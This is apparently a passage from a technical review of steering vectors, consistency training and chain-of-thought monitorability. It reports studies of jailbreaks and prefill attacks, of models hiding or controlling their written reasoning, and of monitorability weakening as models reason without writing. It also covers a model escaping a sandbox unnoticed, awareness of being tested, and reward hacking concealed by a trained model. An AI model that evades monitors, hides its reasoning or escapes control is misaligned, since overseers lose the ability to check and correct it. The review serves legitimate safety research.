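| Instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.08 | 3.52 | 3.17 |
| Instruction and three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.60 | 3.34 | 3.54 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 2.04 | 1.64 | 0.01 |
| Vector trained on answer pairs | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.69 | 1.90 | 1.13 |

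In the general domains, steering vectors work as well as prompts at level 1. At level 3, the difference-of-means method has almost no effect. For most of these exact targets, the search selected a strength of 1, the lowest it selected for any target, so stronger steering evidently did not help.

One likely reason is that "(i.e.," belongs in only one or two places in an answer. A vector strong enough to produce it there also makes it more likely everywhere else, as with the features that made Troitskii and colleagues' model write "wait" over and over. A prompt can also include the exact characters, while the vector has to capture them from example answers.

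Prompts work better at every level for reasoning patterns, including in the Qwen and Llama models that Xu and colleagues also tested. But some of the test questions measure how a model talks about reasoning more than how it reasons. In one, the model has to explain how it decides whether a move in a board game is allowed, and the example answer is that it sticks to the stated rules and deduces what must follow. A model could learn to write such sentences without getting any better at deduction.

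### What a prompt does to the activations

A prompt also works by changing activations, since the model reads the instruction through its attention layers. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this change directly. They took a response that a model had written with an instruction in the prompt, then ran the same response through the model without the instruction. For the token at position i, the effect of the instruction at a given layer is

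Δ(i) = x(i, with instruction) − x(i, without instruction)

The response tokens are identical in both runs, so the difference comes from the instruction.

The effect of an instruction to be sycophantic (to flatter users and agree with them) varied greatly from token to token. It was strong at the ends of sentences and at points where the response could either turn flattering or stay neutral, but close to zero at many other tokens. A fixed vector adds the same amount at every token. If the instruction moves four successive activations by 4, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.7, a fixed vector with the average length of 2 pushes about half as hard as the instruction does at the first and last tokens, and at least ten times as hard at the middle two.

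Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors to imitate the prompt, with a small probe to set the strength at each token:

x′ = x + α × max(0, w · x + b) × z

Here z is the steering vector, α is an overall strength, and w and b are the probe's trained parameters. If w · x + b is negative, the method adds nothing. Training adjusts w and b to bring the steered activations close to the prompted ones, using only responses in which the prompt had worked. The training target is therefore a set of activations, but a text prompt produced them.

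They tested the method on three character traits: sycophancy, malice and making things up. Stronger steering usually brings out more of a trait but makes the text less coherent, so they compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. The scores below run from 0 to 100. All the vectors except the difference of means had the prompted activations as their target.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
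|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength helps a lot when the vector acts at one layer. Adding vectors at every layer helps even more, and varying the strength then makes little difference. A plausible reason is that the model's own layers correct some of the misplaced steering. Heyman and Vandeputte found that even a fixed vector's effect began to resemble the uneven pattern of the prompt in later layers.

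These results weaken the case that prompting is inherently more reliable. On AxBench, the all-layer version with varying strength scored higher than prompting on both the smaller Gemma model (0.87 compared with 0.73) and the larger one (1.12 compared with 1.08). In the smaller model, however, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

Prompting still worked better for some precise instructions. On a version of IFEval with rules about format and language, the all-layer vectors that did best on average scored within about four points of prompting in three models, but 14 points below it in Gemma-2-9B. Heyman and Vandeputte had trained these vectors to make the prompted responses more likely, because matching activations worked less well on this test. Some of the rules contain a number, such as how many sections to write. A prompt can state that number, but a single vector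 for "write in sections" cannot encode it.

### Learning how hard to push

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, also let the strength depend on the current activation, but they trained it on example text. Their formula is

x′ = x + (c · x + b) d

The direction d comes from a probe. Training changes only c and b, with a separate pair for each layer, to make the example completions more likely. Suppose d is (1, 0), c is (0.5, 1) and b is −1. For the activation (1, 2), the strength is 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5, so the method adds (1.5, 0). For (2, 0), the strength is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the activation does not change.

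Like GPT-6 Astra's edit, this is close to rank-1 LoRA. The main difference is that LoRA learns everything, including its direction, from the completions.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, translation and shifting the sentiment of a review. They compared it with a fixed steering strength, LoRA and ReFT, which trains a small change to the activations. Each method had 10 example completions per task, and the prompts did not say what the task was. The averages below leave out the task of removing refusals, at which only the steering methods succeeded.

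| Model | Fixed strength | Context-dependent strength | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 58.3% | 62.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 86.3% | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1% | 88.4% | 77.9% | 84.9% |

Context-dependent steering performs best in the three larger models, although its lead over LoRA in Llama-3.1-8B is too small to mean much with 50 test prompts per task. Both forms of fine-tuning outperform it in the smallest model.

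Varying the strength improves accuracy more on some tasks than on others. For sentiment, accuracy was 87.5% with a varying strength and 86.0% with a fixed one. For GSM8K, it was 76% with a varying strength and 42% with a fixed one, though the results varied widely between models. This fits the pattern in SteerEval. A model can be positive throughout a review, but a step-by-step solution needs different things at different points.

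The comparison with fine-tuning is uneven because the steering methods had extra information. In addition to the 10 completions, they used up to 200 prompts labelled for whether each contained the relevant concept. Hsu and colleagues point out that such labels are much easier to obtain than completions. When the researchers replaced the probe's direction with a random one, average accuracy over all 11 tasks fell by 12 to 22 points, so the labelled prompts may account for much of the lead over LoRA.

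Even random directions worked fairly well. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with a learned strength scored 72%, while the probe's direction with a fixed strength scored 65%. For that model, choosing when and how strongly to steer mattered more than using a meaningful direction.

Varying the steering strength is not enough by itself, however. Hsu and colleagues also tested an earlier method that multiplies a fixed vector by the output of a probe, which detects when steering is relevant, and it did about as well as the fixed vector alone. Vitenko also got disappointing results when using a probe to protect useful checks. A probe is trained to recognise a situation, whereas the numbers in c are trained to set the amount of steering that makes the right text more likely.

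Reliable control also leaves other abilities intact. Hsu and colleagues steered models towards GSM8K, then tested them on all 11 tasks. Context-dependent steering did about as little damage as LoRA, but with other target tasks, LoRA and ReFT sometimes caused severe losses that context-dependent steering avoided.

### Steering a reasoning-distilled model

These benchmarks mostly used ordinary instruction-tuned models, and Liu and Sreedhar found that the benchmark results may not carry over to reasoning models. They wrote 470 questions, each meant to elicit one of 11 biases, such as ignoring base rates or judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They used a probe to find a bias direction in the activations just before the answer begins, and added that direction at strengths from −5 to +5.

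In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of biased answers on the three most vulnerable categories fell steadily from 69% to 31% as the strength of the intervention rose, and no outputs were incoherent. When the same procedure was applied to a model of the same architecture distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share moved only slightly at each of four layers, and in no consistent direction. At layer 31, its highest and lowest values differed by 5 percentage points.

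A probe could still detect the bias in the distilled model's activations. The problem may be timing. The researchers read the direction before the chain of thought began, but they found that how easily biased cases could be separated from unbiased ones changed during the reasoning, so a direction that is meaningful at the start may not be halfway through.

Steering can work on reasoning models. Venhoff and colleagues changed how much the same distilled Llama model backtracked, using vectors derived from passages within the reasoning. Liu and Sreedhar limit their claim to fixed vectors at the strengths they tried.

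### Consistency training on text and on activations

Both versions of consistency training use pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only a question or request, and the wrapped prompt adds something that should make no difference, such as "I like answer A". Training aims to make the model treat the wrapped prompt as if it were the clean one.

Chua and colleagues introduced the token version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), in 2024. The model first answers the clean prompt. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. If the answer has tokens y(1) to y(T), the loss is

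L(BCT) = −(1/T) × sum over t of log P(y(t) | wrapped prompt, y(1), …, y(t−1))

Irpan and colleagues introduced the activation version, activation consistency training (ACT), in 2025. Its loss is the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts:

L(ACT) = average over l and t of ‖h(l, t, wrapped) − h₀(l, t, clean)‖²

Here l is the layer and t is the position in the prompt. The clean activations h₀ come from the model before training and stay fixed. If a clean activation is (1, 2) and the wrapped one is (3, 1), the squared distance is 2² + 1² = 5.

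BCT's loss compares responses and doesn't directly constrain how the model processes the prompt. ACT's loss compares only prompts, and only over the tokens they share at the end, because training on all positions proved unstable. In "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2 + 2?", the shared part is "What is 2 + 2?" Those tokens are the same in both prompts, but in this one attention has carried information about the user's preference into their activations.

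Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. While the model read a prompt containing a user's wrong suggestion, they replaced its activations at every layer and position with those from the same prompt without the suggestion. The model then avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing activations at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

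Training the same model with ACT produced less than half of this effect. The trained model avoided the suggestion 64% of the time. The patched model shows what would happen if the training loss reached zero, but even a loss that is simple to define can be hard to reduce that far.

### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested sycophancy with wrong suggestions from users, and they tested jailbreaks, which word a harmful request so that the model fulfils it instead of refusing. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong suggestion, and how often jailbreaks succeeded on one of the two test sets.

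| Model | Suggestion avoided, untrained | ACT | BCT | Jailbreak success, untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

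The two methods do equally well on sycophancy, averaging about 77%. BCT blocks far more jailbreaks in every model, partly because it makes models refuse more in general. When Irpan and colleagues tested Gemini on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, it answered an average of about 94% before training, 88% after ACT and 76% after BCT. They chose these requests to be difficult, so the effect on everyday use would be smaller.

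How researchers use text matters as much as the choice between text and activations. Another text-based method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one. It beat both ACT and BCT on sycophancy in the smallest Gemma model, but in Gemini it lowered the share of suggestions avoided from 86% to 73%. Training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its MMLU accuracy from 90% to 66%. BCT avoids that problem because it trains the model on its own answers.

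Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, repeated the comparison with two more activation-matching methods. One matches the activations inside the feed-forward part of each layer, and the other matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They measured how much more often a model picks a wrong answer when the user suggests it. On held-out questions, averaged over five models, attention matching removed 98% of this increase, ACT 96%, feed-forward matching 81% and BCT 22%.

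This result seems to conflict with the earlier tie, since both groups tested Gemma 3 4B. In Irpan and colleagues' experiment, BCT helped the model about as much as ACT did. In Gautam and colleagues' later experiment, suggestions raised the rate of wrong answers on MMLU by 52 points both before and after BCT, but by almost nothing after ACT. Differences in training may explain this. Irpan and colleagues tried a range of learning rates and kept the best run for each method, whereas Gautam and colleagues trained a small LoRA with a single pass over 4,000 prompts. BCT may have needed more training than that, so the results are better evidence that activation targets work quickly than that text targets cannot work.

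The results also depend on the test. On a set of sycophancy questions from Anthropic, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, BCT and ACT both lowered the average rate across five models from 90% to about 80%. BCT's average depends heavily on Gemma 3 27B, where it lowered the rate from 92% to 46%. ACT did better on each of the other four models.

On jailbreaks, BCT had almost no effect on average in this experiment, again unlike in the earlier one. Attention matching lowered the success rate on one test set from 35% to 27%, but it raised one model's compliance with harmful requests, that of Qwen3-4B, from 6% to 27%. The results for ACT are unclear because a summary table gives it the same figures as BCT, but according to the detailed results, the researchers did not test it.

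### Prefilled answers and repeated rejection

BCT has a clear advantage when the problem lies in the response. In a prefill attack, someone writes the first words of the model's answer so that it starts by agreeing to a harmful request. Gautam and colleagues measured how much this raised compliance. They also studied repeated rejection, in which a user rejects every answer for 20 turns without saying why. As the rejections continue, Gemma 3 27B increasingly writes as if in distress. A Gemini model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, and the table shows the share of replies that scored at least 5 at the last turn.

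| Test | Untrained | BCT | ACT | Attention matching | Feed-forward matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added compliance after prefill, Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 0% | 50% | 46% | – |
| Added compliance after prefill, Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 0% | 80% | 36% | – |
| Frustrated replies, open-ended tasks | 62% | 0% | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Frustrated replies, maths puzzles | 89% | 0% | 87% | 91% | 95% |

The activation targets made frustration worse on the open-ended tasks. On the maths puzzles, they had little effect on the last turn but raised the average rating over the conversation from 4.5 to between 5.3 and 6.1. Matching activations doesn't explain all of this, because a control model with ordinary instruction tuning also became more frustrated on the open-ended tasks, rising to 78%, although it improved on the puzzles.

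BCT also trained the model more directly on the desired behaviour in these two tests. For prefill attacks, its loss included a small term that trained the model on ordinary refusals. For rejection, its targets were calm answers, some of which another model had rewritten to suit the conversation. Both are legitimate uses of text, but they train the model on more than consistency.

The effects of BCT can depend on the order of information in the prompt. Gautam and colleagues tested whether biographical facts about a villain would lead the model to take on that character's values. After BCT training against frustration, the model resisted somewhat better when the facts came before the question. When they came after it, the average alignment score fell from 78 to 48 out of 100, while the activation methods left it nearly unchanged. The model may have learned to cooperate calmly with whatever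 the user said last.

BCT worked much better when the training targeted this threat directly. After training on facts about one villain, the model refused to take on any of 44 personas, 43 of which were new to it. ACT and attention matching gave only partial protection. Feed-forward matching also stopped the model from adopting personas, but made its answers less aligned when the facts described harmless people.

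### Why the place of supervision matters

An activation target can work only if the tokens being compared appear in both the clean and the wrapped text and the unwanted influence reaches their activations. A user's suggestion before a question meets both conditions, because the question appears in both prompts and its tokens can attend to the suggestion.

Prefilled answers fail the second condition. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so prefilling the start of the response does not change the prompt's activations. This means ACT's loss starts at zero, so training should in principle leave the model unchanged. The jump from 36% to 80% in Gemma must therefore have some other cause, which Gautam and colleagues do not identify.

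Repeated rejection mostly fails the first condition. The wrapped text is a long conversation, but the clean text is only the original question, so the rejected answers and the user's replies have no counterparts in it. Gautam and colleagues included those turns in the comparison anyway, because the question alone would have given almost no signal. Many activation patterns can satisfy such a loss, and they need not produce a calm reply. BCT doesn't need matching tokens in the prompt, only an example of what the model should write.

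Both groups also found signs that the two signals change the model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, and training it with ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. In the same model, Gautam and colleagues found that training on the three activation targets shifted the residual stream in similar directions, while BCT shifted it in an unrelated one. But BCT had not reduced sycophancy in their version of the model, so this direction may be weak evidence of how BCT works when it succeeds.

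For reasoning models, control matters most during the chain of thought, which is part of the response. ACT applies only up to the end of the prompt, and the model can still attend to the user's suggestion at any later step. BCT can use the reasoning as a training target, though this may also teach the model not to mention the suggestion. Neither comparison settles which method works better during the chain of thought, because Irpan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off, and Gautam and colleagues mostly used ordinary chat models.

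## Which shows more about why the model reasons as it does?

When a model stops mentioning a user's suggestion, it may have stopped following the suggestion or only stopped writing about it. The written reasoning can look the same in both cases. The activations should differ, because the suggestion can influence the answer only through them. However, activations are lists of numbers that someone has to interpret.

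Written reasoning is usually the better place to start because it covers the whole solution in words anyone can read. Activations can show things the model never writes, and researchers can run causal experiments on them, but they are easy to misinterpret. Activations became more important during 2026, as the newest models did more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

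A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly represents what led the model to its answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a cue to the prompt, such as a user's remark that they like answer A, and finding cases where the cue changes the answer. If the model argues for A on other grounds without mentioning the remark, its chain of thought is unfaithful. The test works only for cues that researchers plant, so passing it doesn't prove that a chain of thought is faithful in general.

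Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from the evidence available. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the term to a model's actions and outputs as well as its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which the observer is itself a leading model reviewing another's actions and written reasoning.

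OpenAI's researchers, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, score it as

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the chain of thought works better than watching actions alone, and that longer chains are usually easier to monitor. It used a kind of measure that multiplies the share of bad runs a monitor catches by the share of harmless runs it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags every run scores 0 because it clears none of the harmless ones.

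Faithfulness depends on the text and the computation behind it, while monitorability also depends on who is reading and what they want to know. Suppose a coding model writes that it will hard-code the output a test expects, but omits most of what led it to that plan. Its reasoning is not fully faithful, but that one sentence is enough for a monitor to detect the cheating. Levy and colleagues' disguised Catalan numbers are the opposite case, because the program uses the numbers it writes, but they mislead the reader.

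### Reasoning without writing it down

A chain of thought is of little use to a monitor if the model can solve the problem without one or can choose what to leave out. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied how training affects these two abilities. They use both as proxies for monitorability, taking an increase in either as a sign that a model will be harder to monitor.

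Models got better at reasoning without a chain of thought when their base model had a lower perplexity, and some changes to the architecture also helped. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, and a lower value means the model predicts text better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A plausible reason lower perplexity helps is that predicting text often requires working something out before the next word. For example, when a textbook gives the answer immediately after a problem, a model can predict the answer better by calculating it internally.

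In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and urges all the leading developers to publish their figures. The post also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping lets information return to earlier layers without a written token, which weakens the argument by Korbak and colleagues that long series of dependent steps must appear in the text.

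AISI tested new models before release, and its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

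### Controlling what the chain of thought contains

In March 2026, models seemed to have little control over their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports tests of 13 reasoning models on problems with instructions for how to write the reasoning, such as avoiding a keyword or using only lowercase letters. The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, then continued to fail. A summary of the research, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% in its final output.

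OpenAI also found that control fell as models reasoned for longer. In one 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on maths cut the control score by more than a factor of ten. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning can also increase control, as can training on text written by other models. The two findings on reinforcement learning may be compatible, because the earlier result comes from one small model trained on a narrow task.

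A little training increases models' control over their reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a study for the evaluation group METR, fine-tuned four open reasoning models on 240 examples each. The examples were the models' own reasoning, edited to follow an instruction, for example by deleting every comma or putting the text in capitals. Average compliance with a different set of instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. In one test, the instruction was to begin and end the reasoning with a statement that it was not suspicious. GPT-OSS-120B left out the second statement before training and included both afterwards.

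Developers are unlikely to train for this on purpose, but ordinary training may have a similar effect. Nishimura-Gasparian points out that the score rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI did not seem sure why. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

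Avoiding a word on request is very different from hiding a plan. Nishimura-Gasparian did not test whether the fine-tuned models had become harder to monitor, and Wang, Low and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies. They still expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. A more direct measure has also fallen for at least one model. In a report quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

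Watching what a model does cannot fully make up for this. AISI put models in simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, with a monitor that saw only their actions. As 凤凰网 reports, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

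Training can also make written reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought C for its mutual information with the model's output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the output, and H(Y | C) is the entropy that remains after someone reads the chain of thought. If a model answers A or B equally often and its reasoning always shows which it will choose, reading the reasoning removes one bit of uncertainty. This training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, such as when developers had compressed it. But reasoning that predicts the answer perfectly can still omit why the model gave that answer. For example, "The best option is A" predicts the answer A whether the model worked it out or copied it from the user.

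### What training on text cannot reach

Unwritten reasoning limits what a developer can do by supervising text. A process grader cannot score a step that the model doesn't write. Similarly, two different computations have the same supervised fine-tuning loss if they give the target tokens the same probabilities, because the loss depends only on those probabilities.

Suppose one model solves a problem, while another recalls the answer from its training data and fills in plausible steps. If they write the same solution, they receive the same outcome reward and the same step scores. Training on that solution changes the weights, and so the hidden computation, but the developer cannot use the text to strengthen solving rather than remembering. Testing the models on new problems with different answers could reveal the difference, but the developer would have to suspect it first.

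### What a steering vector proves

Steering can provide evidence about causes that reading activations with a probe cannot. If a model backtracks more whenever researchers add a vector, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, then the vector's direction matters for backtracking. A probe that detects backtracking shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model might not use it.

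It is harder to prove that the vector represents backtracking inside the model. It might represent doubt, which often leads to backtracking, or it might push the activations into a state that never occurs in normal use. People who name a vector after its effect usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. Hewitt tests two claims from a version of the hypothesis that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024: that more of a direction means more of its concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

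Hewitt trained vectors by gradient descent to make example responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. One of the tasks was to write responses with a negative tone. He found a single vector with four uses, which is a counterexample to the claim about strength. He also found two useful vectors whose sum had an unrelated effect, which is a counterexample to the claim about addition.

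A handful of neurons could produce such effects. Let a be the amount of some direction in an activation, and suppose that later neurons use it to calculate scores for two behaviours:

score A = max(0, a) − 2 × max(0, a − 1)

score B = max(0, a − 1) − 2 × max(0, a − 2)

Doubling the strength a from 1 to 2 lowers A's score from 1 to 0 and raises B's from 0 to 1, so behaviour B replaces behaviour A. A neuron can also respond only to two directions together. If b is the amount of the second direction, max(0, a + b − 1) is 0 when one amount is 1 and the other is 0, and 1 when both are 1.

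A label that fits a vector at one strength may therefore be wrong at another. This matters for methods that vary the strength from token to token, and for anyone who tests two vectors separately and then uses them together.

### Are these vectors too unusual to matter?

Hewitt trained his vectors to have four uses, whereas someone who averages the activations from backtracking passages is not trying to build such a vector. Hewitt expects this objection and sees no reason to call averages more natural. He argues that an average of activations with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better. He invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples.

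That is a fair challenge. The experiments prove that common language models can process directions in this way, but they don't show how often an ordinary steering vector changes its meaning.

A lot of evidence also supports linear structure, and Hewitt accepts much of it. Simple probes can recover many properties from activations, and adding vectors often has the intended effect. Some apparent exceptions are orderly too. For example, models arrange the days of the week in a ring, and a linear calculation can still recover the days from it. Hewitt advises treating linearity as a useful approximation and testing each intervention thoroughly, rather than trusting a vector because of the method used to make it.

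### Reported and actual risk-taking

Ordinary vectors can have misleading labels too. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models while they filled in a questionnaire about themselves and while they did a risk-taking task. They applied each vector at the same strength in both settings and compared its effect with that of random vectors.

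Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking or of general personality traits changed the questionnaire answers more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 comparisons, but they changed behaviour in the tasks more than random vectors did in none of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the tasks changed behaviour in all 16 comparisons but left the questionnaire answers within the range produced by random vectors.

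Only vectors built from task instructions affected both, and only weakly. Much of that effect came from wording. After the researchers removed 12 directions associated with particular words, mostly words for quantities, these vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, while vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74%.

A researcher who tested the description-based vectors only with questionnaires could easily have labelled them "risk-taking", even though they changed how the model describes itself without changing its behaviour. The result also means that a model's description of itself is weak evidence about what it will do.

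Kocielnik and colleagues found that adding vectors worked much as the linear hypothesis predicts. When they added a vector that changed behaviour to one that changed self-report, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the model reported and took opposite levels of risk in 77% of cases, so it could describe itself as cautious while taking more risks.

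These findings don't show that a chain of thought is equally detached from behaviour. The model answered the questionnaire and did the task in separate conversations, so its answers about itself could not influence its choices. A chain of thought can influence them, because it becomes input for every later step.

### Describing activations in words

The natural language autoencoders that Vitenko used for steering can also read activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Both parts of the autoencoder start as copies of the model under study.

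1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an activation R(z).
3. Training makes the squared distance ‖h − R(z)‖² as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance.

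Nothing in this reward requires the descriptions to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both parts on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. They measured quality as

share explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

The autoencoders explained 30% to 40% of the variance after training on summaries and 60% to 80% by the end of training. The researchers also tested whether the two parts had developed a private code. Reconstruction got only slightly worse when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

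The descriptions still contain many false details. A description of an activation from a text on Korean history might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check claims about the text, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

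Steering provides an indirect check. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the edit into a steering vector and added it at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Because the edit changed only the word for the reward, it is better evidence about the model's reasoning than a vector that promotes the word "odd". But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

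### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Developers mostly notice this recognition when the model writes that it may be in a test, so they can miss it when the model doesn't write so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, and a language model checked whether any token's description referred to a test. Its judgements matched the researchers' on 97% of 186 descriptions. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs that Claude was aware of being tested. In seven of those ten, Claude's text never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

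Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers tried to change its belief and checked whether the measurement changed too. They steered the model with vectors made by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with one that did not. Steering towards awareness of being tested raised the measurement in all six evaluations, and steering away from it lowered the measurement. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. This lowered the measurement or left it unchanged in every case, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

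This is good evidence that the method detects something related to awareness of tests, but the percentages have little meaning by themselves. One flagged token is enough to flag a transcript, so sampling more tokens would raise the percentages. If each description had an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, sampling 50 tokens would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of transcripts. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was only 4%, so false alarms must be much rarer than 1%.

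The written reasoning revealed more in one evaluation, which gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected that suspicion. Sampling 50 tokens from thousands can easily miss the relevant passage, but the autoencoder's descriptions showed no sign of the suspicion even at tokens next to where the model wrote it. An activation at one token and one layer is only a small part of what the model computes.

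The choice of layer also matters. In another experiment, Anthropic used a model it had trained to exploit known errors in how reward models score answers and to hide that it did so. An AI agent with an autoencoder could discover this motive without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoder features did not help. At a later layer, however, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned some of the individual errors but never the motive that connected them.

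### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | What the model wrote, and so what later steps could use | Whether the text omits something that mattered |
| Editing the chain of thought | Whether a passage affects what follows | What the model would do for reasons it never writes |
| Probing activations | Whether a property can be predicted from them | Whether the model uses that information |
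| Adding a steering vector | Whether that change to the activations alters the output | Whether the label is right, and whether the model makes the same change itself |
| Describing activations in words | Possible explanations that nobody had thought to test | Whether a particular claim is true |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed more than one of these to investigate a puzzling answer by Opus 4.6. They asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. Someone who read only the answer would assume that the tool had returned 491, while someone who also saw the tool's output might conclude that the model had lied about it.

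The descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and the model drew more on this early answer than on the tool's 492.

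## What does each approach cost?

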